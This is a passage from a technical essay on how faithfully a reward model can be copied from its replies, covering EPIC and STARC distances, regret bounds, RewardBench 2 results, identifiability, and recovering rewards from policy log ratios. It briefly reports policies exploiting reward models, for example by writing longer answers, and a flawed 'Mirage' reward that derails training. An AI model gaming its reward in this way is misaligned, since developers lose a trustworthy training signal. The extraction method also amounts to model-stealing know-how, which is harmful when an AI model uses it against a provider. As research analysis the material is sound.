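Rank correlation is no better here, because both Kendall's and Spearman's versions would make the copy look very faithful. Kendall's is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is 0.98. Spearman's is the correlation between positions in the two rankings, which is 0.985.

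If the copy had instead moved the worst answer from 100th to 51st, it would also have made 49 errors and agreed with the original on 99.0% of pairs, but it would still have ranked the best answer first. A copy could even rank the best answer first and the other 99 in reverse order. It would agree with the original on just 2% of pairs, yet lose nothing when used only to pick the best answer.

It would be odd to call that last copy faithful. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a smaller example of the same problem. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but an agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B, the agent correctly chooses A when A is available. When it isn't, the agent chooses C, the option the user likes least. Low regret in one situation is therefore weak evidence of low regret in another. A policy that cannot produce the best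 answer, perhaps because it is a smaller model, is in the same position as the agent without A.

Agreement also doesn't measure the size of the leads. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by 100 leaves every verdict the same, but in the mortgage example it would shrink the lead from 0.8 to 0.008. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the best policy would then give answer A only 1.6% more often than B, instead of about five times as often. The copyist could correct this by dividing $\beta$ by 100 too, but only if they noticed that the scale had changed.

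A single fidelity figure also doesn't show whether a copy mostly overrates or underrates answers. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had eight language models judge whether cited sources were relevant to a claim and supported it, and compared 1,248 decisions per model with labels that a person had reviewed. Judges with similar F1 scores, a standard summary of accuracy, differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and how often they rejected good ones. A policy trained on a lenient judge would learn that bad citations often pass. Similarly, two copies of a reward model could have equal fidelity even if one mostly overrates answers, and a policy trained on that copy could learn that bad answers often score well.

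### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Comparing the scores themselves takes the sizes into account again, but it also counts differences that have no effect on training. Researchers have therefore built distances that first remove those differences. EPIC and STARC are the two most relevant here.

Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) for agents that take many steps. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ depends on the agent's current state $s$, its action $a$ and the next state $s'$. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. So does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ is any function that gives each state a value and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Shaping is like paying a courier for every kilometre closer to the destination and charging the same amount for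 every kilometre further away. Without discounting, every route from the depot to the destination earns the same total bonus, so the courier has no reason to change route.

The calculation has two steps. The first removes any shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random, so the formula adjusts each reward by the average rewards on offer in the states at either end of the step. The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted reward functions over a sample of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

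$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. If a chatbot's whole answer counts as a single action, the first step is to subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. This suits reward models because comparisons between answers to the same prompt provide no information about that average.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC has trouble with learned reward models. EPIC's first step samples states independently of each other, so it evaluates the model on transitions that may be nothing like the training data, where the model's rewards are inaccurate.

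The EPIC distance doesn't help with the 100 answers. If the copy assigns the same set of scores as the original but in its own order, the correlation is 0.985 and the EPIC distance is 0.086, so the copy looks very close to the original.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, built to track regret more tightly. A function $c$ removes shaping, along with any differences in reward that average out over an action's random outcomes. Dividing by a measure of size, $n$, removes scale. A metric $m$ then measures how far apart the results are:

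$$d(R_1,R_2) = m\left(\frac{c(R_1)}{n(c(R_1))},\; \frac{c(R_2)}{n(c(R_2))}\right)$$

This distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions put all policies in the same order. It also limits the damage. If $R_2$ likes policy $\pi_2$ at least as much as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs, as $R_1$ measures it,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\cdot d(R_1,R_2)$$

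where $U$ is a constant for the environment. A matching lower bound guarantees that a large distance always comes with some switch that $R_2$ approves and $R_1$ finds costly. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC offers neither bound in this form. EPIC does have an upper bound of its own, but that one depends on the overall size of the rewards. If the rewards are large and the best policy earns only slightly more than the worst, a loss that looks negligible against the first figure can be nearly everything that was at stake.

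In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778. A STARC distance with the same choice of norm reached 0.856, and the best choice of simple norm raised that to 0.873.

The constant $U$ usually gets too little scrutiny. For the 100 answers, a STARC distance that uses the ordinary Euclidean norm is 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the regret is about half of the range. With 10,000 answers, and the 5,000th best ranked first, the distance falls to 0.017 but the regret is still half of the range. So $U$ has to be at least ten times larger in the second case, and it keeps growing with the number of possible answers. A STARC distance that uses the largest single difference instead of a Euclidean average is about 1 in both cases, so it detects the error. But finding the largest difference requires scoring every answer, whereas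 a sample is enough to estimate an average. Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances agree up to a constant factor, but that factor can be enormous in a space as large as the set of possible chatbot answers.

Estimating the distance from samples also introduces error. In a simulated robot arm, the team compared a reward function with a shaped version of itself. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90, compared with 1.38 for a random reward function. The estimates ranked several rewards correctly by closeness, but they were too inaccurate to support a guarantee.

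EPIC and STARC ignore scale by design, so they would give a perfect result to a copy with every score divided by 100. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls scaling and shifting "policy-preserving" changes, which is correct for an agent that simply maximises reward. But training a language model with a KL penalty trades reward against drift from the original model, so scale matters unless the copyist adjusts the penalty weight $\beta$ to match.

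### When low error guarantees low regret

Fluri and colleagues proved that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret, and the 100 answers are a small example of this. For single answers to a prompt, a short proof shows why this is so and when a guarantee does hold.

Let $D$ be the distribution of answers on which the copyist checks the copy, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the gap between the two models' scores on those answers. A trained policy will give some answers more often than they appear in $D$. Let $K$ be the largest factor by which either the policy trained on the original or the one trained on the copy does so. The copy can lead its policy astray by underrating the answers the original would have favoured, and by overrating the answers it favours itself. Averaged over each policy's answers, neither error can exceed $K\varepsilon$, so

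$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}|r-\hat r| + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat r}}|r-\hat r| \;\le\; 2K\varepsilon$$

How much regret a small average error allows depends on $K$. Suppose the copy is exact except on one unusual kind of answer, which makes up one in 10,000 of the test answers and which the copy overrates by 5 points. The average error is only 0.0005. But if those answers are really almost 5 points worse than the best one, the copy ranks them first. A policy that maximises the copy's score then learns to give only those answers, and its regret is almost 5. Here $K$ is 10,000. A lower average error would not rule this out, because the same fault could affect an even rarer kind of answer.

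A guarantee exists if the test data give every possible answer some minimum probability. $K$ is then bounded, and a small enough average error makes the regret arbitrarily low. This is realistic for a small maze but not for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so at least one has a test probability of at most $10^{-470}$, and the average error would have to be even smaller to guarantee low regret.

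Limiting how far the policy can move is more practical. In best-of-$N$ sampling, a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. This makes any given answer at most $N$ times as likely as before. If the test answers came from the same language model, the expected loss from selecting among 16 candidates with the copy instead of the original is therefore at most $32\varepsilon$.

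The KL penalty also limits how far the policy can move from the reference model. Under the best policy, no answer is more than $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ times as common as in the reference model, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If that gap is 2 for both models and $\beta$ is 0.5, $K$ is at most 55 and the bound is somewhat useful, provided the test answers come from the reference model and the regret counts the penalty as well as the reward. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit on $K$ rises to about 485 million, which is too large for the bound to be useful. These are worst cases, and experiments are needed to measure how quickly real training goes wrong.

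Gleave and colleagues proved a bound of the same shape for agents that take many steps:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $R$ is the original reward function, $\|R\|_2$ is its overall size, and $K$ is again a measure of how much more often a transition occurs under the trained policies than in the test data. They also built a reward function, "Mirage", to show what happens when $K$ is huge. It was for a maze in which a point has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

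| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random movement | EPIC distance, expert movement | EPIC distance, mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random or expert movement, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than the regression model does, yet training on it failed badly. Random movement rarely reaches the distant spot, and an expert has no reason to go there. A mixture of the two reaches that spot and reveals the flaw, because the expert moves get the point round the wall and the random ones take it away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend test data with broad coverage of plausible situations. This is also good advice for anyone copying a reward model, though they can't expect to cover language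 as thoroughly as a maze.

### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

People who build reward models rarely compute EPIC or STARC. They instead report accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers marked as better or worse. A copy's benchmark score measures how often it agrees with those labels, so it doesn't show how closely the copy matches the original. The score also has the problem just described, because the benchmark's answers are not the ones a policy will write during training.

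*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, provides the best evidence on whether this matters. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factuality, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the first version.

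The benchmark predicted performance in best-of-$N$ sampling well. Malik and colleagues had a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, then used each of 113 reward models to choose among them. A reward model's benchmark score correlated with the quality of its choices at 0.87.

The results were different for reinforcement learning. The team used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 all raised that average to around 60.

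Some of the reward models with the best scores did much worse than this. If the reward model came from a different starting model than the policy, training often failed to improve the policy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly with the Tulu policy, even though both descend from the same Llama base model. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from different prompts than the ones used to train the policy. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-$N$ results well and reinforcement learning results poorly. One reason may be that picking from 16 candidates can't take a policy very far from where it started, while PPO can. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They tested a single small policy, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

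This suggests matching the copy's base model to the policy the copy will train. The copyist can choose that base model, though not the original's.

Later papers report similar findings. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily mean a better result on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality, and that vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised their scores by writing longer answers, while those trained with a 72-billion-parameter one kept answer lengths much more stable. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. Each supervised the training of the same policy under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while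 the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Two judges are a small sample, but they show that similar accuracy doesn't ensure similar results.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a policy currently writes, training is slow, however accurately the scores rank the answers. The same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's answers and nearly identical scores to another's, so the best reward model for training depends on the policy. A slightly inaccurate copy could therefore, in principle, train a policy faster than a more accurate one, even if the policy doesn't exploit the copy's errors.

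*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures of accuracy that weight each of a reward model's errors by its likely harm to training. Ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings as equally harmful, although some do no damage and a few help. The weighted measures usually correlated better with the trained model's performance across the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, but the correlation could still be weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models against individual users' preferences, claims a significantly higher correlation with both best-of-$N$ and PPO results than other benchmarks. The benchmark's developers made this comparison themselves and measured success at personalisation, so it may not extend to other uses.

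To measure the regret, a copyist has to train a policy on the copy and then use the original reward model to score that policy's answers. This takes more queries, and the makers of commercial chatbots mostly don't sell access to their reward models.

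## What no number of queries can reveal

Some differences between reward models do not affect their replies, so no number of queries can reveal them. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would distinguish it from every other reward function. Most kinds of reply a copyist can get do not make the reward function identifiable. Some leave much more undetermined than others, and how much this matters depends on what the copy is for.

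### Reward functions that produce the same data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives the most general treatment. It represents a source of data as a function $f$ that takes a reward function and returns everything the source would ever produce, such as a verdict on every possible pair of answers. If $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, no amount of that data can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The paper groups together reward functions that produce identical data and calls this grouping the invariance partition of $f$. With unlimited queries, a copyist can learn which group contains the original, but not which member of the group it is.

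This may do no harm. Let $g$ be the function that returns whatever the copyist wants in the end, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of reward functions, because every member of the group then serves equally well. The same data can be good enough for one use and useless for another.

Their theorems cover agents that take many steps. For demonstrations, which record the agent's own behaviour, the result depends on how the agent chooses its actions. If it only ever takes the best actions, its behaviour reveals which actions are best and little else. If it is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it takes better actions exponentially more often, its behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change that leave the behaviour the same. One is potential shaping, as in the courier's bonus for getting closer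 to the destination. The other is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same.

What comparisons reveal depends largely on whether the judge makes mistakes. A judge who always picks the sequence of actions with the higher total reward never reveals the scale of the rewards, and in some environments reveals little beyond the order of the sequences. A judge whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, becoming rarer as the difference in total reward grows, also reveals the sizes of those differences. Given unlimited data, this noisy judge is therefore more informative than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. A judge who picked the wrong sequence 10% of the time, however large the difference, would reveal only the order.

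All of this gets simpler for a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt. The prompt is the state, the answer is the only action, and the episode then ends. There is only one outcome, so S′-redistribution has nothing to move. Shaping reduces to adding a constant to every answer to the same prompt. The results become:

- A policy that always gives the best answer reveals which answer that is. Any reward function that puts it first fits the data.
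- A Boltzmann-rational policy reveals every lead between answers to the same prompt, if the copyist knows how noisy it is. One constant per prompt remains unknown.
- Noiseless verdicts reveal the order and nothing more. In longer tasks, totals can show that one reward outweighs two others together, but a single answer has no total to add up.
- Bradley-Terry verdicts reveal the leads and again leave one constant per prompt unknown.

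The last result leaves slightly more undetermined than the corresponding theorem, which leaves only a single constant, shared by all starting states. The theorem allows the judge to compare episodes that begin in different states, but raters of chatbots normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the undetermined constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

Asking a judge to choose between gambles would recover some of the information that noiseless verdicts leave out. If a perfectly consistent judge is indifferent between getting answer B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, B's reward is halfway between the rewards of A and C. Skalse and colleagues show that enough such choices determine everything about the rewards except the scale and the constants. Someone copying a reward model could ask a chatbot to make these choices, but its answers might have little to do with the reward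 model behind it.

### Reading the reward off a policy

For a copyist who can query only the policy, the starting point is the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, it reads

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

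Taking logarithms, multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Anyone who knows $\beta$ and both models' probabilities can compute the first term but not the second, because $Z(x)$ depends on the rewards they are trying to find. The second term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's.

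Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this identity to train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They replaced the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with the log ratio, which makes the unknown term cancel. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) calls the log ratio the "implicit policy reward". A copyist can use the identity to work back from a finished policy to the reward.

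Take a prompt with three possible answers, which the reference model gives equally often. Let $\beta$ be 1.

| Answer | Original's reward | Reference probability | Policy probability | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.69 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | −1.31 |

The recovered values are all too low by $\log Z(x)$, which is 1.31, but the differences between them are exactly right. If the original had given these answers 12, 11 and 10, the policy would have been the same, because the extra factor of $e^{10}$ cancels. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 with $\beta = 2$ would also have produced the same policy, since only $r/\beta$ enters the formula. Someone who assumed $\beta = 1$ would recover 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31 in all three cases.

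Rafailov and colleagues prove that, among reward functions that differ only by a term depending on the prompt, the log ratio gives the one for which $Z(x)$ equals 1. The recovered score therefore measures an answer relative to what the reference model usually writes for that prompt. The log ratios for a prompt are all zero whether the original reward model gives every answer −5 or +5.

The reference model matters more than this example suggests, because without some knowledge of it, the copyist can't use the policy to rule out any rewards. Suppose the copyist sees the same policy, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, but not the reference model. If the reference model already had those probabilities, the original must score all three answers equally. But any other rewards are also possible. For any choice of $r$, dividing the policy's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling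 them gives a reference model from which that reward would have produced this policy.

If a copyist uses a public base model in place of the true reference model, the recovered reward includes an extra term, $\beta \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_{\mathrm{guess}})$, which rewards whatever the true reference model did more often than the substitute. If the true reference model wrote bulleted lists twice as often, the extra term would reward bulleted lists whether or not the original reward did. Rafailov and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with Anthropic's dialogue data, because an unknown model had written the replies. They built a substitute reference by training a public model on the preferred replies. That was good enough for training a new policy, but it is a weaker basis for inferring the reward used to train someone else's.

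### What each kind of access leaves open

The table assumes unlimited queries and a policy fully optimised by training. A feature is "fixed" if the replies determine it and "open" if they don't.

| Replies | Order within a prompt | Relative size of leads | Scale | Level across prompts | Answers the policy never gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical scores | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed |
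| Verdicts with Bradley-Terry noise of known size | fixed | fixed | fixed | open | leads fixed |
| Verdicts without noise | fixed | open | open | open | order fixed |
| Policy probabilities, reference and β known | fixed | fixed | fixed | open | open |
| Policy probabilities, reference known, β unknown | fixed | fixed | open | open | open |
| Policy probabilities, reference unknown | open | open | open | open | open |

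Plain text doesn't need its own row in the table. If the chatbot samples its answers at random, repeating a prompt enough times reveals their probabilities, though long answers would take far more repetitions than anyone could run. If it always returns its single most likely answer, the copyist learns much less. That answer may not have the highest reward, because the reference model can favor it strongly enough to outweigh a small difference in reward. Rubric grades don't fit the table because nobody knows the function that turns a chatbot's preferences into a mark out of ten. Rounding alone would hide some differences in reward, since two answers that both deserve about a seven get the same mark however often the copyist asks.

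Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of access helps when they leave different things undetermined. Noiseless comparisons show which of two answers scores higher, even for answers the policy never gives. The policy's probabilities show how much higher one answer scores than another, but only among answers it does give. Even together, they can't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another.

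An unknown level does no harm in ordinary training or best-of-$N$ sampling, but it matters for an absolute threshold. Suppose the original scores the answers to one prompt 2, 1 and 0 and the answers to another 5, 4 and 3, and a developer discards every answer below 1.5. The developer keeps one answer to the first prompt and all three to the second. A copy that uses log ratios gives both sets the same scores, so no threshold could reproduce this result. The copy also wouldn't help find the prompts that the chatbot handles worst, or pick the best tenth of a large collection of answers to different prompts.

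But the level of the original's scores may not mean much either. If its developer trained it only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the Bradley-Terry loss would have been the same at any level. The level then comes from the base model and the details of training rather than from the raters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and not "an absolute measurement device". Someone who copies the model from numerical scores can still reproduce the level exactly.

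An unknown scale is harmless if the copyist trains from the same reference model with the value of $\beta$ they assumed when recovering the reward, because the errors in $\beta$ and in the scale cancel. They don't cancel when the copy is added to other rewards. If answer A scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while B scores 0 and 1.5, A has the higher total. But if the helpfulness copy is at half scale, A's total falls to 1 and B ranks higher.

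Unknown constants for each prompt don't change which answer wins when rewards are simply added, because they raise or lower every answer's total by the same amount. They can change the winner when rewards are combined in other ways. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) recommends passing each reward through $\log \sigma$ before adding them, so that improving an already good answer counts for less than fixing a bad one. With the numbers above, A gets −0.82 and B gets −0.89, so A still wins. If both helpfulness scores rise by 3, a change that no comparison between A and B could detect, A gets −0.70 and B gets −0.25, so B wins. The transformation requires a zero point for every prompt, which comparisons don't provide.

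Opinions differ on how much is missing if the copyist knows only how the reward model ranks answers. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This holds for choosing the best of several candidates. *InfAlign* (2024) shows one way to make it hold for training too, by replacing each score with roughly the answer's percentile among the reference model's answers to the same prompt. Every increasing transformation of a reward gives the same percentiles, so a copy that ranks answers correctly would do exactly as well as the original.

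Percentiles discard the sizes of the leads, though, and those sizes matter when an action has uncertain results. Suppose a chatbot can either answer a vague question immediately or ask for clarification, which leads to an excellent conversation half the time and an irritated user the other half. If the original reward model scores the excellent conversation 2 and the irritated user 0, asking is worth 1 on average. Answering immediately is better than asking if it scores 1.5 and worse if it scores 0.5, but the three outcomes rank in the same order either way. Skalse and colleagues single out noiseless comparisons because they can leave the best policy undetermined, whereas most other kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment that produced them.

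The last column of the table matters most to someone who wants to train a model that is stronger than the original policy or does a different job. Under the formula, the policy gives an answer zero probability only if the reference model does, whatever the reward. The log ratio is then undefined, because it involves dividing zero by zero. A policy that never writes in Welsh therefore can't be used to work out how its reward model would score Welsh. Verdicts are better here because the copyist can write the answers to be judged, but some verdicts must compare new material with old. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if comparisons stay within one domain, such as code, and never cross into another, there is no basis for comparing scores between the domains. The copy will still score both, but those scores will depend on how its base model happens to generalise.

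### When the policy is not what the formula assumes

Everything recovered from a policy so far depends on the policy being the exact optimum of a known objective. Real policies aren't exact optima, because developers stop training early, train in several stages with different rewards, and use algorithms that only approximate the objective.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how much error results from assuming the wrong behavioural model, which is the rule for how a reward function produces behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning needs such a rule to infer the reward function from behaviour. The copyist assumes a rule $f$, but the data come from a different rule $g$. With unlimited data, the copyist settles on some reward function $\hat R$ for which $f(\hat R) = g(R)$, where $R$ is the original. The assumption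 is robust if every such $\hat R$ is equivalent to $R$ for the purpose at hand.

The results depend on that purpose. A copyist who assumes a Boltzmann-rational policy will still identify the best actions under a fairly loose condition: if and only if the real policy gives every action some probability and gives the best ones the highest. Their setting has no reference model, which is equivalent to having a uniform one in the example above. With any other reference model, the copyist can identify the best answer only if training increased its probability by the largest factor.

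Getting the whole ranking of policies right is harder than identifying the best actions. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann assumption still guarantees the right ranking if the assumed amount of noise is wrong, but not if the assumption is wrong in any other way. If the agent is instead assumed to be perfectly optimal, any error in that assumption removes the guarantee of identifying even the best actions.

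Stopping training early can have either effect. Suppose it stops when all the policy's log ratios are half their optimal values. The three answers then have probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, the same as with $\beta = 2$, and the copyist recovers the right reward at half scale. This does little damage if training has gone equally far on every prompt. But if training is complete on mathematics questions and only halfway there on mortgage questions, the leads on mortgage questions will look half as large as they should relative to those on mathematics questions. The copy will still rank the answers to each prompt correctly, but it will give too little weight to mortgage questions when scoring a policy that trades quality on one subject for quality on the other.

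Training can also miss answers, because it reinforces only those the policy samples. Suppose the example had a fourth answer, with a reward of 3, that the reference model gives once in a million tries. The best policy would give it about five times as often. If training never samples it and its probability stays at one in a million, its log ratio is 0, which places it between A and B. The copy then ranks the best answer second, and no further queries to this policy would correct the mistake.

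Some algorithms don't aim for the assumed optimum. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that the policy GRPO settles on doesn't have the exponential form behind the log-ratio identity. For the three answers above, with $\beta$ still at 1 and very large groups, its analysis implies probabilities of about 0.74, 0.17 and 0.09. A copyist who applied the log ratio would rank the answers correctly but recover a lead of 1.49 for A over B and 0.57 for B over C, when both are really 1.

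A copyist who knew that the developer had used GRPO could substitute the right formula and recover the relative sizes of the rewards, but not their scale. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 produce the same policy as rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation separately for each prompt. The policy therefore doesn't show on which prompts the original reward model gave one answer a large lead. With groups of two, each answer's adjusted reward is +1 or −1, so even the relative sizes are lost, and any three rewards in descending order would produce probabilities of about 0.58, 0.24 and 0.18. In practice $\beta$ is often far smaller than 1 (Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of 0.04 in a popular software library), so real probabilities would be more lopsided, but the same information would be lost.

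Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can lead to a reward function almost as far from the original as possible, measured by a STARC distance. This holds under the Boltzmann assumption, or any other in which the policy changes continuously with the reward. For example, if the three answers have rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the policy's probabilities are 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330. An error that moved 0.7 percentage points from A to C would reverse the recovered order.

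This is less serious than it sounds for someone copying a reward model, because STARC distances ignore scale. Reversing the order of three nearly equal rewards counts as a total failure, even though picking the wrong answer in this example would lose at most 0.02. Skalse and Abate note that their proof only shows a problem for reward functions that are close to zero everywhere, which they consider unlikely in practice. A reward model could still give nearly equal rewards to different answers on many individual prompts, and the preferences recovered for those prompts would be mostly noise.

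Data from one policy cannot show that the behavioural model is wrong, because any policy that gives every answer some probability is exactly optimal for some reward function. For example, the log ratio between a base model and a version of it trained on French novels is a well-defined "reward", although no reward model was involved. With a commercial chatbot, the log ratio combines the effects of all the training between the two models, including supervised training and any later safety training. Experimenters have also recovered many different rewards from a single model's behaviour. Outsiders could test the behavioural model if they had two policies trained from the same reference model on the same reward but with different penalties, but they rarely do. The two policies' log ratios should agree, apart from scale and a constant for each prompt.

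Tool use adds a difficulty that single answers don't have, because an agent's behaviour reveals only the average reward for an action whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose an agent can run a search that finds the right page half the time, and its behaviour shows that searching is worth 1 on average. The reward could be 1 whatever happens, or 5 for finding the page and −3 for failing. If the search tool improves and succeeds nine times in ten, searching is still worth 1 under the first reward function but 4.2 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that, for every standard behavioural model, a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly in one environment can be as wrong as possible in another, even if the two environments differ only slightly. The same happens if the copyist is slightly wrong about how the tools respond or how heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

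## How sparse and noisy answers limit a copy

A copyist has a limited number of queries, and some of the replies may be wrong, so a copy can be inaccurate even where unlimited queries would settle what the original prefers. How much this limits the copy depends on how much each reply reveals, what kind of errors the replies contain, and which prompts the copyist asks about.

### How much one verdict reveals

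A pairwise verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information. Ten thousand verdicts carry at most 10,000 bits, the size of 1,250 characters of plain text. Predictable verdicts carry less. If the original model picks answer A 98% of the time, each verdict carries about 0.14 bits on average.

If the verdicts vary in line with Bradley-Terry, repeating a comparison gradually reveals the size of the lead. Let $p$ be the chance that A wins. Each verdict then has a Fisher information of $p(1-p)$ about the lead, which measures how well it distinguishes one value of the lead from nearby values. After $n$ comparisons of the same two answers, the standard error, or typical size of the mistake in the estimated lead, is about

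$$\text{SE} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}$$

When the answers are equally good, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25, and estimating A's lead with a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 comparisons. When A leads by 4, $p$ is 98.2% and $p(1-p)$ is only 0.0177, so the same precision takes about 5,700. The copyist has to infer the lead from how often B wins, which is only about 100 times in those comparisons. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that the worst-case error has no upper limit unless the rewards are bounded.

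A rough estimate of a large lead is often enough to predict how often A beats B. A wins 98% of the time if it leads by 4 and 99% if it leads by 4.5. The gap between 4 and 4.5 matters more in training, because the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\text{lead}/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 1, that factor is 55 for a lead of 4 and 90 for a lead of 4.5.

A chatbot's numerical grades can vary from one run to the next, so they may not be much more informative than verdicts. Shah and colleagues show that when both are noisy, the error falls at the same rate with the number of replies, apart from a constant factor. The better choice then depends on how noisy each is. If a judge's grades vary with a standard deviation of 1 on the reward scale, 200 grades for each answer give the lead to within about 0.1. Verdicts also take 400 queries for an evenly matched pair, but they take more as the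 lead grows, while grades don't. An ordinary reward model that returns its raw scores has no such noise, so two queries are enough.

A copyist could also ask for a ranking of several answers at once. Seven answers have 5,040 possible rankings, so one reply can carry up to 12.3 bits of information. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that, with enough data, fitting whole rankings is more precise than splitting them into pairs and treating each pair as a separate comparison. OpenAI split rankings into pairs when it trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

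### From single pairs to a whole reward function

Nobody can repeat every possible pair 400 times. As Sun and colleagues point out, language-model training often involves more answers than comparisons, so the average answer appears in fewer than two comparisons. If every answer had its own unrelated score, most leads would be impossible to work out, because no chain of comparisons would link the two answers. A copy can avoid this problem by using features that answers share. If it learns from one pair that the original gives higher scores to answers with worked examples, it can apply that to answers nobody has compared.

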